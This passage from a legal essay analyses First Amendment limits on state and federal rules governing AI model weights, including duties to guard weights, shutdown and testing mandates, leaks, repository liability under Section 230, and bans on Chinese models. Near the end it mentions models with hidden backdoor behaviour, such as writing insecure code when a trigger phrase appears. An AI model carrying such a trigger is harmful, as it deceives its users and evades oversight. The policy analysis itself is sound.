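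The words "unreleased" and "unauthorized" keep this duty from limiting publication. The statute defines neither, but a company that publishes its weights has authorised the transfer, and the weights are then no longer unreleased. A company that only lets customers use the model through its servers has not released the weights, so on the most natural reading the duty still applies.

By the time it releases a new model either way, the company must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. No official has to approve the report. Developers with less revenue must publish a shorter one.

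Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company whose weights are stolen by a foreign spy agency may not have to report the theft to the state unless someone is killed or injured. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers that break the law, including by failing to follow the framework.

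### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally broader. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to "avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks", in the words of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). An earlier text on the New York State Senate's website also counted the theft, "inadvertent release" or "escape" of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing the bill in December 2025, and signed the amendment containing them in March 2026.

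The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the whole original article. It drops the bar on releasing dangerous models and repeats California's item on unreleased weights almost word for word. It covers companies of the same size as California's law does, if they develop, deploy or operate their models at least partly in New York, and requires the same kinds of published framework and release report. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, but as in California, a theft of weights counts only if someone is hurt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

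One provision looks more like a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts with a new state office and paid a share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement at least every two years. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day on top of other penalties.

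### Federal rules

Congress had not agreed on a federal framework by August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that lawmakers were still fighting over whether states should keep the power to legislate on AI. President Trump's June 2026 order created only a voluntary review of new models, and the Commerce Department had already abandoned its 2025 export control on weights. Federal law can still require a particular company to restrict access to its weights, through an export order like the one Anthropic received in June or through a defence contract.

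In June two House members released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would create federal requirements for frontier models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains that it would also bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of models, but would still let them regulate distribution. A duty to secure weights before release might count as regulating development. If so, the draft would block the state rules that raise the fewest First Amendment problems, while still allowing bans on publishing weights, which raise the most.

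### The duties under the four positions

| Rule | *Bernstein* and *Junger* | *Corley* | Third Circuit's 2026 decision | Cases on instructions for crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard unreleased weights (California, New York) | Stands, because nobody needs permission to publish | Stands, because it barely burdens speech | Stands, because storing a file expresses nothing | Stands, because these cases give developers no added protection |
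| File a statement before deploying (New York) | Probably stands, because officials have no stated power to refuse | Stands if the paperwork and fee are modest | Stands, unless the release is expressive and the burden is heavy | Stands, for the same reason |
| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | A licence needs clear criteria, deadlines and court review; a flat ban needs proof of real harm | Depends on the evidence of harm and the narrower options | Stands, unless the publisher shows expressive use and the ban then fails scrutiny | Clearly stands only against someone who means to help criminals or knows that a particular recipient is one |

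California and New York let each company choose its own precautions, so a developer's best objection to the duty to guard weights has little force against their statutes. The objection is that security costs money and makes it harder to share a model with outside researchers. If weights are speech, the developer could support it by comparing the duty to a law requiring newspapers to lock up their drafts, which courts would view with suspicion.

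New York's filing rule is more vulnerable to challenge. In *Watchtower Society v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to go door to door promoting a cause, even though the village issued permits routinely and for free. The Court was concerned about people who wanted to stay anonymous or speak spontaneously. Those concerns hardly apply to a company with $500 million in revenue, but they would apply to a hobbyist if the state extended the filing rule to small developers.

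Both statutes can also restrict a release through the company's own promises. If a company's framework said it would not publish the weights of any model that can help make a biological weapon, and the company published them anyway, the attorney general could seek a penalty. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) supports the state, because the Supreme Court let a source sue two newspapers that had broken a promise not to name him and described the restriction as self-imposed. The comparison is imperfect because the newspapers promised freely, while the states require a framework. Still, the company decides what its framework says about open release and can change it before releasing the weights.

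### A standard that no open release can meet

A security duty can be strict without limiting publication. A state could require two employees to approve every use of unreleased weights and forbid the company to keep the file on any computer connected to the internet. Complying would be expensive, but the company could still publish the weights whenever it wanted. Publishing would also end the expense, because the company would have no reason to guard a file that anyone could download.

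A legislature might close that gap by extending the duty to all weights, for instance by requiring the developer to ensure that no unapproved person ever obtains a copy. The developer could comply only by never publishing the weights, so a court should treat the rule as a ban even if the legislature calls it a cybersecurity standard. The government would have to justify withholding every model the rule covers, including harmless ones.

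A standard can also be impossible for only some open releases. The version of SB 1047 defended in Lawfare exempted developers from its precautions if they certified that their model lacked the dangerous abilities. With that exemption, such a rule bans the release of only certain models, and the government can defend it with evidence about those models. Without the exemption, the rule bans open release itself.

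The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Standards for storing unreleased weights would still let developers choose whether to publish them. A standard requiring every model to have safeguards that users cannot remove would effectively ban publishing weights, since no downloadable model could meet it.

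### Keeping control after release

In September 2026 Governor Newsom set up a working group to propose, within two months, ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws. One question for the group is whether developers must be able to switch their models off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that Anthropic agreed in October that every leading company should be able to do this. Anthropic warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and preferred narrower steps such as turning off a single AI agent or cutting off one customer. OpenAI also supported shutdown controls.

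All these measures depend on the company running the model itself. A developer that has published its weights cannot shut down other people's copies. It could build a remote check into the software it supplies, but users could run the weights with other software without it. A duty to be able to shut down every copy would therefore prohibit any open-weight release by a covered company, even of a model that had shown no dangerous ability in tests. The government would struggle to defend such a broad rule under *Corley*, because it would have to explain why the developer must be able to shut down even a harmless translation model.

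A shutdown duty becomes a limit on publishing when it extends to copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting its duty to models that the developer controlled. Lawmakers could still require a developer that discovers a danger after release to warn users and publish a corrected version, since neither requires recalling released copies. An order to take the file off the developer's own website would restrict further publication and need separate justification.

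Anthropic also proposed that California's attorney general be able to ask a court to pause a model that poses a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The order could stop the model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI did not support this. If weights are speech, an order against releasing them would be a prior restraint. The company could still publish the weights if the order covered only internal use. Anthropic's proposal would at least require the government to go to court first, which an ordinary licence does not.

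### Tests that delay publication

SB 53 lets developers decide how long to test, and they can publish the required report on the same day as the model. A state could instead require specified tests before release. This would delay publication, but nobody could block it if the tests had a fixed length and the developer could publish afterwards whatever the results. Under *Corley*, the state would need to show that the tests reveal real dangers and take no longer than necessary. For a model with a three-month lead, 30 days of testing would use up a third of that lead, and six months would use up all of it.

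The testing duty becomes a limit on publishing when the developer has to wait for a decision from somebody else, such as an official who judges whether the results are good enough, or the only approved evaluator, who has a long queue. In the second case, the developer cannot publish while waiting, even if the statute gives nobody the power to refuse.

A condition on releasing weights would be harder to challenge in court if it depended on secret tests. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the federal order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. That scheme is voluntary, so a company can decline to take part. If Congress made release depend on a classified score, a developer whose model failed might be unable to find out why or show a judge that the test was flawed.

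### Leaks

A law that punishes an employee for copying unreleased weights and posting them online does stop a willing publisher, but the employee had no right to take the file. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court said that neither reporters nor their sources are immune from conviction for stealing documents, even newsworthy ones. Laws on theft, trade secrets and confidentiality agreements likewise apply to the employee, even one who sincerely believes in open models.

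California's and New York's statutes place duties on the company and do not punish the leaker. The company's framework must address "internal" parties, so the company has to plan for disloyal employees, and it risks a penalty if it ignores its plan. A leak that happens despite the promised precautions is not itself a violation. New York's Act gives victims of a leak no right to sue, but it preserves remedies under other law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*), so they could still try an ordinary negligence claim.

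SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if they report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to act. It would not protect an employee who posted the weights to prove that they were dangerous, but it would probably protect one who sent the attorney general the test results, which would reveal the danger without releasing the weights.

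Someone who reposts a leaked file has a better First Amendment argument than the person who took it. In *Bartnicki*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for a radio host who had broadcast a recorded call between union leaders but played no part in recording it. The Court stressed that the call concerned a public issue and did not decide whether the same result would apply to trade secrets. A journalist who published leaked emails about a hidden danger would have a strong claim under *Bartnicki*. The claim would be weaker for someone who reposted model weights so that others could run the model, and that person would first have to show that the weights are speech.

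California's courts considered similar facts in the trade-secret case over DeCSS. In 2003, the state's Supreme Court allowed an injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had reposted the program, if the trade-secret claim was sound. An appeals court overturned the injunction in 2004 because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. Trade-secret law may therefore stop the first few people who repost leaked weights but not later ones. A legislature could make reposting illegal even after the secret was out, but the government would have to defend this as a ban on publishing, because the law would no longer protect the developer's control of its file.

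### Duties to publish safety plans

The duty to publish a framework raises a separate question because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013 on that ground. The California law requires developers to post summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continues. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that he treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient test that courts often use for factual, uncontroversial disclosures. He added that xAI might still win later. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI,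 2026).

Requirements to produce safety plans may be harder to defend than requirements to produce data summaries. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to demand facts rather than judgements, and an assessment of catastrophic risk is largely a judgement. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required companies to give opinions.

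Even if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the duty to guard weights could remain in force. Both states' statutes allow a court to remove an invalid part and keep the rest, so a company might still have to write and follow a security plan that it no longer had to publish.

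## Hosts, links and model repositories

Most people who download open weights get them from a repository such as Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists upload models. If a government cannot reach a model's developer, perhaps because the developer is abroad or anonymous, it could instead act against the repository, the pages that link to it, or the companies that keep it online. These intermediaries did not make the model and may not know what it can do, so they have some legal defences that a developer lacks.

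### The order against linking to DeCSS

When Judge Kaplan first ordered Eric Corley to take DeCSS off his website, Corley responded with what he called "electronic civil disobedience", linking to many other sites that offered the program. Kaplan held that linking counts as offering or providing a tool that Congress has banned if the link starts a download or leads to a page with little on it except the program. He found links to sites with plenty of other content harder to judge. He reasoned that if the *Los Angeles Times* happened to have DeCSS somewhere on its website, linking to the newspaper would not amount to trafficking in the program.

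Kaplan also feared that people would stop linking if they risked liability for whatever was at the other end. He borrowed a solution from libel law, which protects people who criticise public officials by requiring strong proof of fault. He would allow an order or damages against linking only on clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for the link:

- knows at the time that the forbidden material is on the linked site;
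- knows that nobody may lawfully offer it;
- creates or keeps the link for the purpose of spreading it.

Corley met all three conditions, since he had collected the links so that people could still get DeCSS. The Second Circuit upheld Kaplan's ban on linking. Judge Newman treated links as he had treated code, reasoning that a link conveys a page's location, which is speech, but also brings the page to the screen, which the law may restrict. Corley objected that a newspaper may print the address of a shop that sells obscene books. Newman answered that the authorities can act against the shop before it sells many copies, but links can spread a file around the world before anyone can stop it.

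Newman rejected Corley's argument that a court must find an intent to cause harm. He declined to decide whether the First Amendment requires a test as strict as Kaplan's, so another judge could accept weaker proof. The ruling concerned only clickable links. Newman noted that a reader can reach a plain web address in about four clicks, so a ban on hyperlinks alone may achieve little. A ban on printing addresses would be much harder to distinguish from a ban on speech.

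### California's suit over gun files

California is testing how far a state can go against people who link to files on someone else's website. On 6 February 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued two Florida companies, the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, and three men who help run them. The California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al* describes how the sites work. Gatalog's home page has ten links, each to a profile on Odysee, a video and file-sharing site that stores the files. CTRLPew's site catalogues the same designs, and its download buttons also lead to Odysee. In January a state analyst downloaded more than 240 files, including designs for over 150 guns and prohibited accessories. State employees had already printed a pistol frame from one of the designs in about seven and a half hours and finished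 the gun in another hour.

The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lets officials sue anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to unlicensed people in California or causes it to be distributed to them. Officials can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A distributor must also compensate people injured by guns made from the code, even if the distributor was not careless. A separate provision, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly promotes or facilitates the unlawful manufacture of guns.

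California did not sue Odysee. According to the complaint, the defendants control the Odysee profiles, approve every file and designed some of the guns, and two of them run a company that sells parts for finishing the guns. If California proves this, the defendants would probably be liable for the links even under Kaplan's test. The state's argument that CTRLPew targets Californians is weaker where it relies on stickers mocking California's gun laws. The stickers are political speech, although they may show that the sellers knew about the laws.

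NRA-ILA's *Information Warfare* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that the complaint never explains why the First Amendment does not protect the files. A plaintiff does not usually have to answer a defence in advance, but California will have to answer this one. Its officials made that harder by calling the files "blueprints" in San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites distributing 3D-printed gun* (2026). The gun-file publishers also compare the files to blueprints, because a blueprint is speech.

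Since January the statute has also required courts to presume that people who own or help manage a website have broken the law if the site makes gun code available to unlicensed Californians and, taken as a whole, encourages visitors to upload the code or make guns with it. The owners and managers can try to rebut this. Kaplan instead required whoever wanted to stop a link to prove knowledge and purpose by strong evidence. If the files are speech, the presumption is open to challenge, because owners who are unsure what they could prove in court may remove lawful files as well.

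### CTRLPew's countersuit in Florida

CTRLPew sued Bonta and Chiu in federal court in Florida on 11 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). The next day, the Third Circuit announced its five factors for deciding whether code is speech, so CTRLPew's lawyers could not have written their complaint to satisfy them. On 27 February the Florida judge adopted the factors and refused temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

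CTRLPew's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 May, supplies many of those facts. It describes the design files as "digital sculptures" that contain no commands for a printer, and says that most users open them on a screen, rotate them and look for hidden jokes. One example is a pistol frame decorated with hearts and a cartoon of Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, which mocks his views on gun serial numbers. Many designs come with guides that contain photographs and political commentary.

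This is far more than Defense Distributed offered in New Jersey. The pistol frame clearly expresses an opinion, and so do parts of the guides. California could reply that a picture of the frame would make the same joke, and that it objects only to the file that lets people print the frame. The amended complaint also adds people who use the site, but not all of them help the claim that the files are art. Trey Bickley mainly views and archives designs. Jonathan Adams wants an unpublished design for a stronger grip because the grip on his homemade gun has broken three times. Adams has a concrete injury, but he wants the file to make a part. A judge who requires the restricted use itself to be expressive could accept Bickley's claim and reject Adams's.

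The Florida suit seeks to keep California's law from restricting publishing and reading in Florida, but not to stop the California case or protect downloads in California. CTRLPew says it cannot reliably tell where an anonymous visitor is, and that its founder, Alexander Holladay, has stopped publishing new designs. By May, California had asked the court in the California case for a preliminary injunction against the defendants and anyone acting in concert with them.

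### Pressure on internet companies

CTRLPew also alleges that California told the court it might have to enforce an injunction through internet providers and social media platforms. A provider that disconnects a website usually disconnects it for everyone, including people in states where the files are legal.

California may not be able to do this without suing those companies. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a judgment against the author of a bad review, and a court ordered Yelp, which was not a party, to remove the review. The California Supreme Court threw out the order against Yelp. Three of the four justices in the majority relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. California would have a better argument against Odysee if it could show that the company was deliberately helping the defendants evade an injunction.

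Officials can also apply pressure without going to court. In 2018, before New Jersey had a law on gun files, its attorney general urged Defense Distributed's internet providers to stop serving the company, as Blackman and Flores recount.

*NRA v. Vullo* limits how officials can pressure companies to suppress other people's speech. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's case proceed. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. New Jersey's attorney general could lawfully tell a provider that he thought the files were dangerous, but he could not threaten to prosecute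 it to make it remove speech he had not shown to be illegal.

A developer who sued an official for pressuring a repository to remove its model would find the case hard to win. The developer would have to show that the model was speech and that the official caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to delete posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that officials caused the particular removals or were likely to cause more. A repository may also remove a model for its own reasons, and its choice of what to carry may be protected speech under *Moody v. NetChoice*.

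### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A repository can therefore defeat many lawsuits over a user's upload, even if it knew about the file and left it up. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones. The person who uploaded the file remains liable.

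California's presumption against website owners may conflict with Section 230. In its analysis, the state Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as making owners presumptively liable "for information posted on their website", which is close to what Section 230 forbids. California could answer that the presumption applies only to sites that encourage gun-making. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a site loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. But the Sixth Circuit held in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) that encouraging people to post is not enough. Section 230 would not protect CTRLPew's founder from a suit over his own designs.

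Section 230 protects hosts of "information", and a file of numbers fits the ordinary meaning of that word whether or not the First Amendment covers the file. A state might argue that a repository distributes a dangerous product instead of publishing information. That argument would be more persuasive if the repository ran the model for visitors or altered it, for example by rounding its weights to make it smaller. A repository that recommends models also risks losing Section 230's protection for those recommendations in the Third Circuit. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), that court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a deadly "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

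Two of Section 230's exceptions matter most for weights. The statute does not limit federal criminal law, so Congress could make it a crime for a repository to knowingly distribute certain models, and prosecutors can already enforce criminal export laws against hosts. It also does not limit intellectual property law, so a copyright owner can sue over an infringing file. A developer whose weights leaked would probably rely on trade-secret law instead. When Congress created a federal right to sue over trade secrets in 2016, it specified that this right is not intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes, so a repository could invoke Section 230 against such a suit, though not against a federal prosecution for stealing trade secrets.

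### What a host has to know or intend

Even where Section 230 does not apply, a host is not automatically liable for what its users do. In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), the Supreme Court ruled for an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were sharing music illegally. A jury had awarded the record companies that sued it $1 billion. The Court held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or designed the service for it, but not merely by showing that the company knew some customers were infringing.

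*Cox* would help a general repository that hosts an infringing model among many lawful ones, though a repository that stores files is more directly involved in the infringement than a company that only provides an internet connection. The decision interprets copyright law, not the Constitution, so Congress could still hold hosts to a stricter standard for dangerous weights.

*Smith v. California* (1959) sets the constitutional minimum for holding distributors liable. Los Angeles had made it a crime for booksellers to have an obscene book in their shops, even if they did not know its contents. The Supreme Court struck down the law, although obscenity is unprotected, because booksellers would sell only the books they had time to inspect and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and testing even one for dangerous abilities can take weeks.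 If weights are speech, or if enough of them are, a law that punished a repository for an upload it knew nothing about would have the same defect.

### A repository with a forbidden model

Congress could avoid that defect by requiring a repository to remove a model only after an official notice that identifies the file. The repository could then find every exact copy automatically by comparing file fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that change if anyone alters the file. But changing a single weight, or rounding all of them, would produce a file with a different fingerprint and nearly the same abilities. A repository could therefore easily comply with a duty to remove exact copies, but it would have to test large numbers of uploads to find every altered version.

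The notice should also come from a court, or be open to quick review by one, because the repository has little reason to defend a stranger's model and would probably obey a mistaken notice. In *Bantam Books*, distributors likewise found it easier to return a book than to fight the Rhode Island commission over it. If the repository alone could contest a notice, a developer might lose its main way of reaching users without a hearing.

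### Pages that link to the model

Kaplan's test works well for pages that link to a forbidden model. A newspaper that links to the model's page in an article about its dangers is reporting news, and a researcher who cites the file is identifying the subject of a study. Neither is trying to spread the model. Someone who keeps an up-to-date list of working downloads after a court has banned the model is in much the same position as Corley.

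Weights take longer to download than DeCSS did. The 140 gigabytes of Llama 3.3 70B take a little over three hours at 100 megabits per second. The delay probably makes no legal difference, because the films in *Corley* took up to six hours to send and the user only has to wait. A better reason to doubt that a link leads directly to harm is that running a large model requires expensive equipment.

Linking to a whole repository should be lawful even if the repository holds one forbidden model. Newman acknowledged that Corley could no longer link to lawful material on sites that carried DeCSS, but he thought those sites could solve this by deleting the program. That answer is unfair to someone who links to a repository for its other models and cannot remove the forbidden one.

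### A mirror abroad

If a foreign site hosts a copy, or mirror, of a forbidden model, an American court usually has no practical way to make the site remove it. The government could still prosecute an American who uploaded the model there, since sending it abroad may violate export rules. It could also ask a court to stop Americans from deliberately directing people to the mirror.

It might also order internet providers to block the site. Pennsylvania tried this with child sexual abuse images, which the First Amendment does not protect. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge struck down the state's law because providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones that shared their addresses. Providers generally cannot block a single page of an encrypted website because they cannot see which page a customer is visiting,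 so blocking one model on ModelScope, a large Chinese repository, would also cut Americans off from many lawful models. A blocking order would therefore be hard to defend even if the First Amendment did not protect the forbidden model.

### Chinese open weights

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that the models would take years to remove later, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), an article on the news site The Record. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

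The rule for contract work should be easy to defend. The government can choose the tools it pays for, and a contractor could still use a Chinese model in its other business. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law removing the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal computers, rejecting the company's argument that Congress was punishing it. A rule that made contractors give up Chinese models everywhere would be harder to defend if it restricted speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt its view of prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS, because the requirement reached beyond the funded programme. The infrastructure rule would also bind companies that receive no federal money. Its best defence is that it regulates how a power company or hospital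 runs its equipment and lets everyone else download and study the models.

The main obstacle to a ban on receiving Chinese weights is *Lamont*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that restricted communist propaganda in the post without banning it. A scholar who downloads a Chinese model to study how it answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre has a strong claim under *Lamont*, because she wants to learn what answers a foreign developer has made it give. A company that wants a cheap coding assistant has a weaker claim, because it would have to show that the weights are speech or that it needs them to speak.

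The government's reason for banning Chinese models would matter a great deal. The concern about data that justified the law in *TikTok v. Garland* applies to a chatbot that sends users' questions to servers in China, but not to weights that a company runs on its own computers, provided the software around them sends nothing out. Officials could instead argue that a model may contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a prompt includes a certain phrase. This reason is legitimate and unrelated to opinion, but they would need to provide evidence of the danger and explain why testing or limiting sensitive uses is not enough. If they banned the models for repeating Beijing's views, the ban would discriminate by viewpoint, as the law in *Lamont* did.

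The president may also lack the power to impose such a ban alone. The emergency law that presidents use for most economic sanctions exempts "information or informational materials" from abroad, including publications, films and artworks. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The statute does not mention model weights, so a challenger would have to persuade a court that weights qualify. Congress could remove the exemption for weights, but a ban would still have to satisfy *Lamont* if weights are speech.
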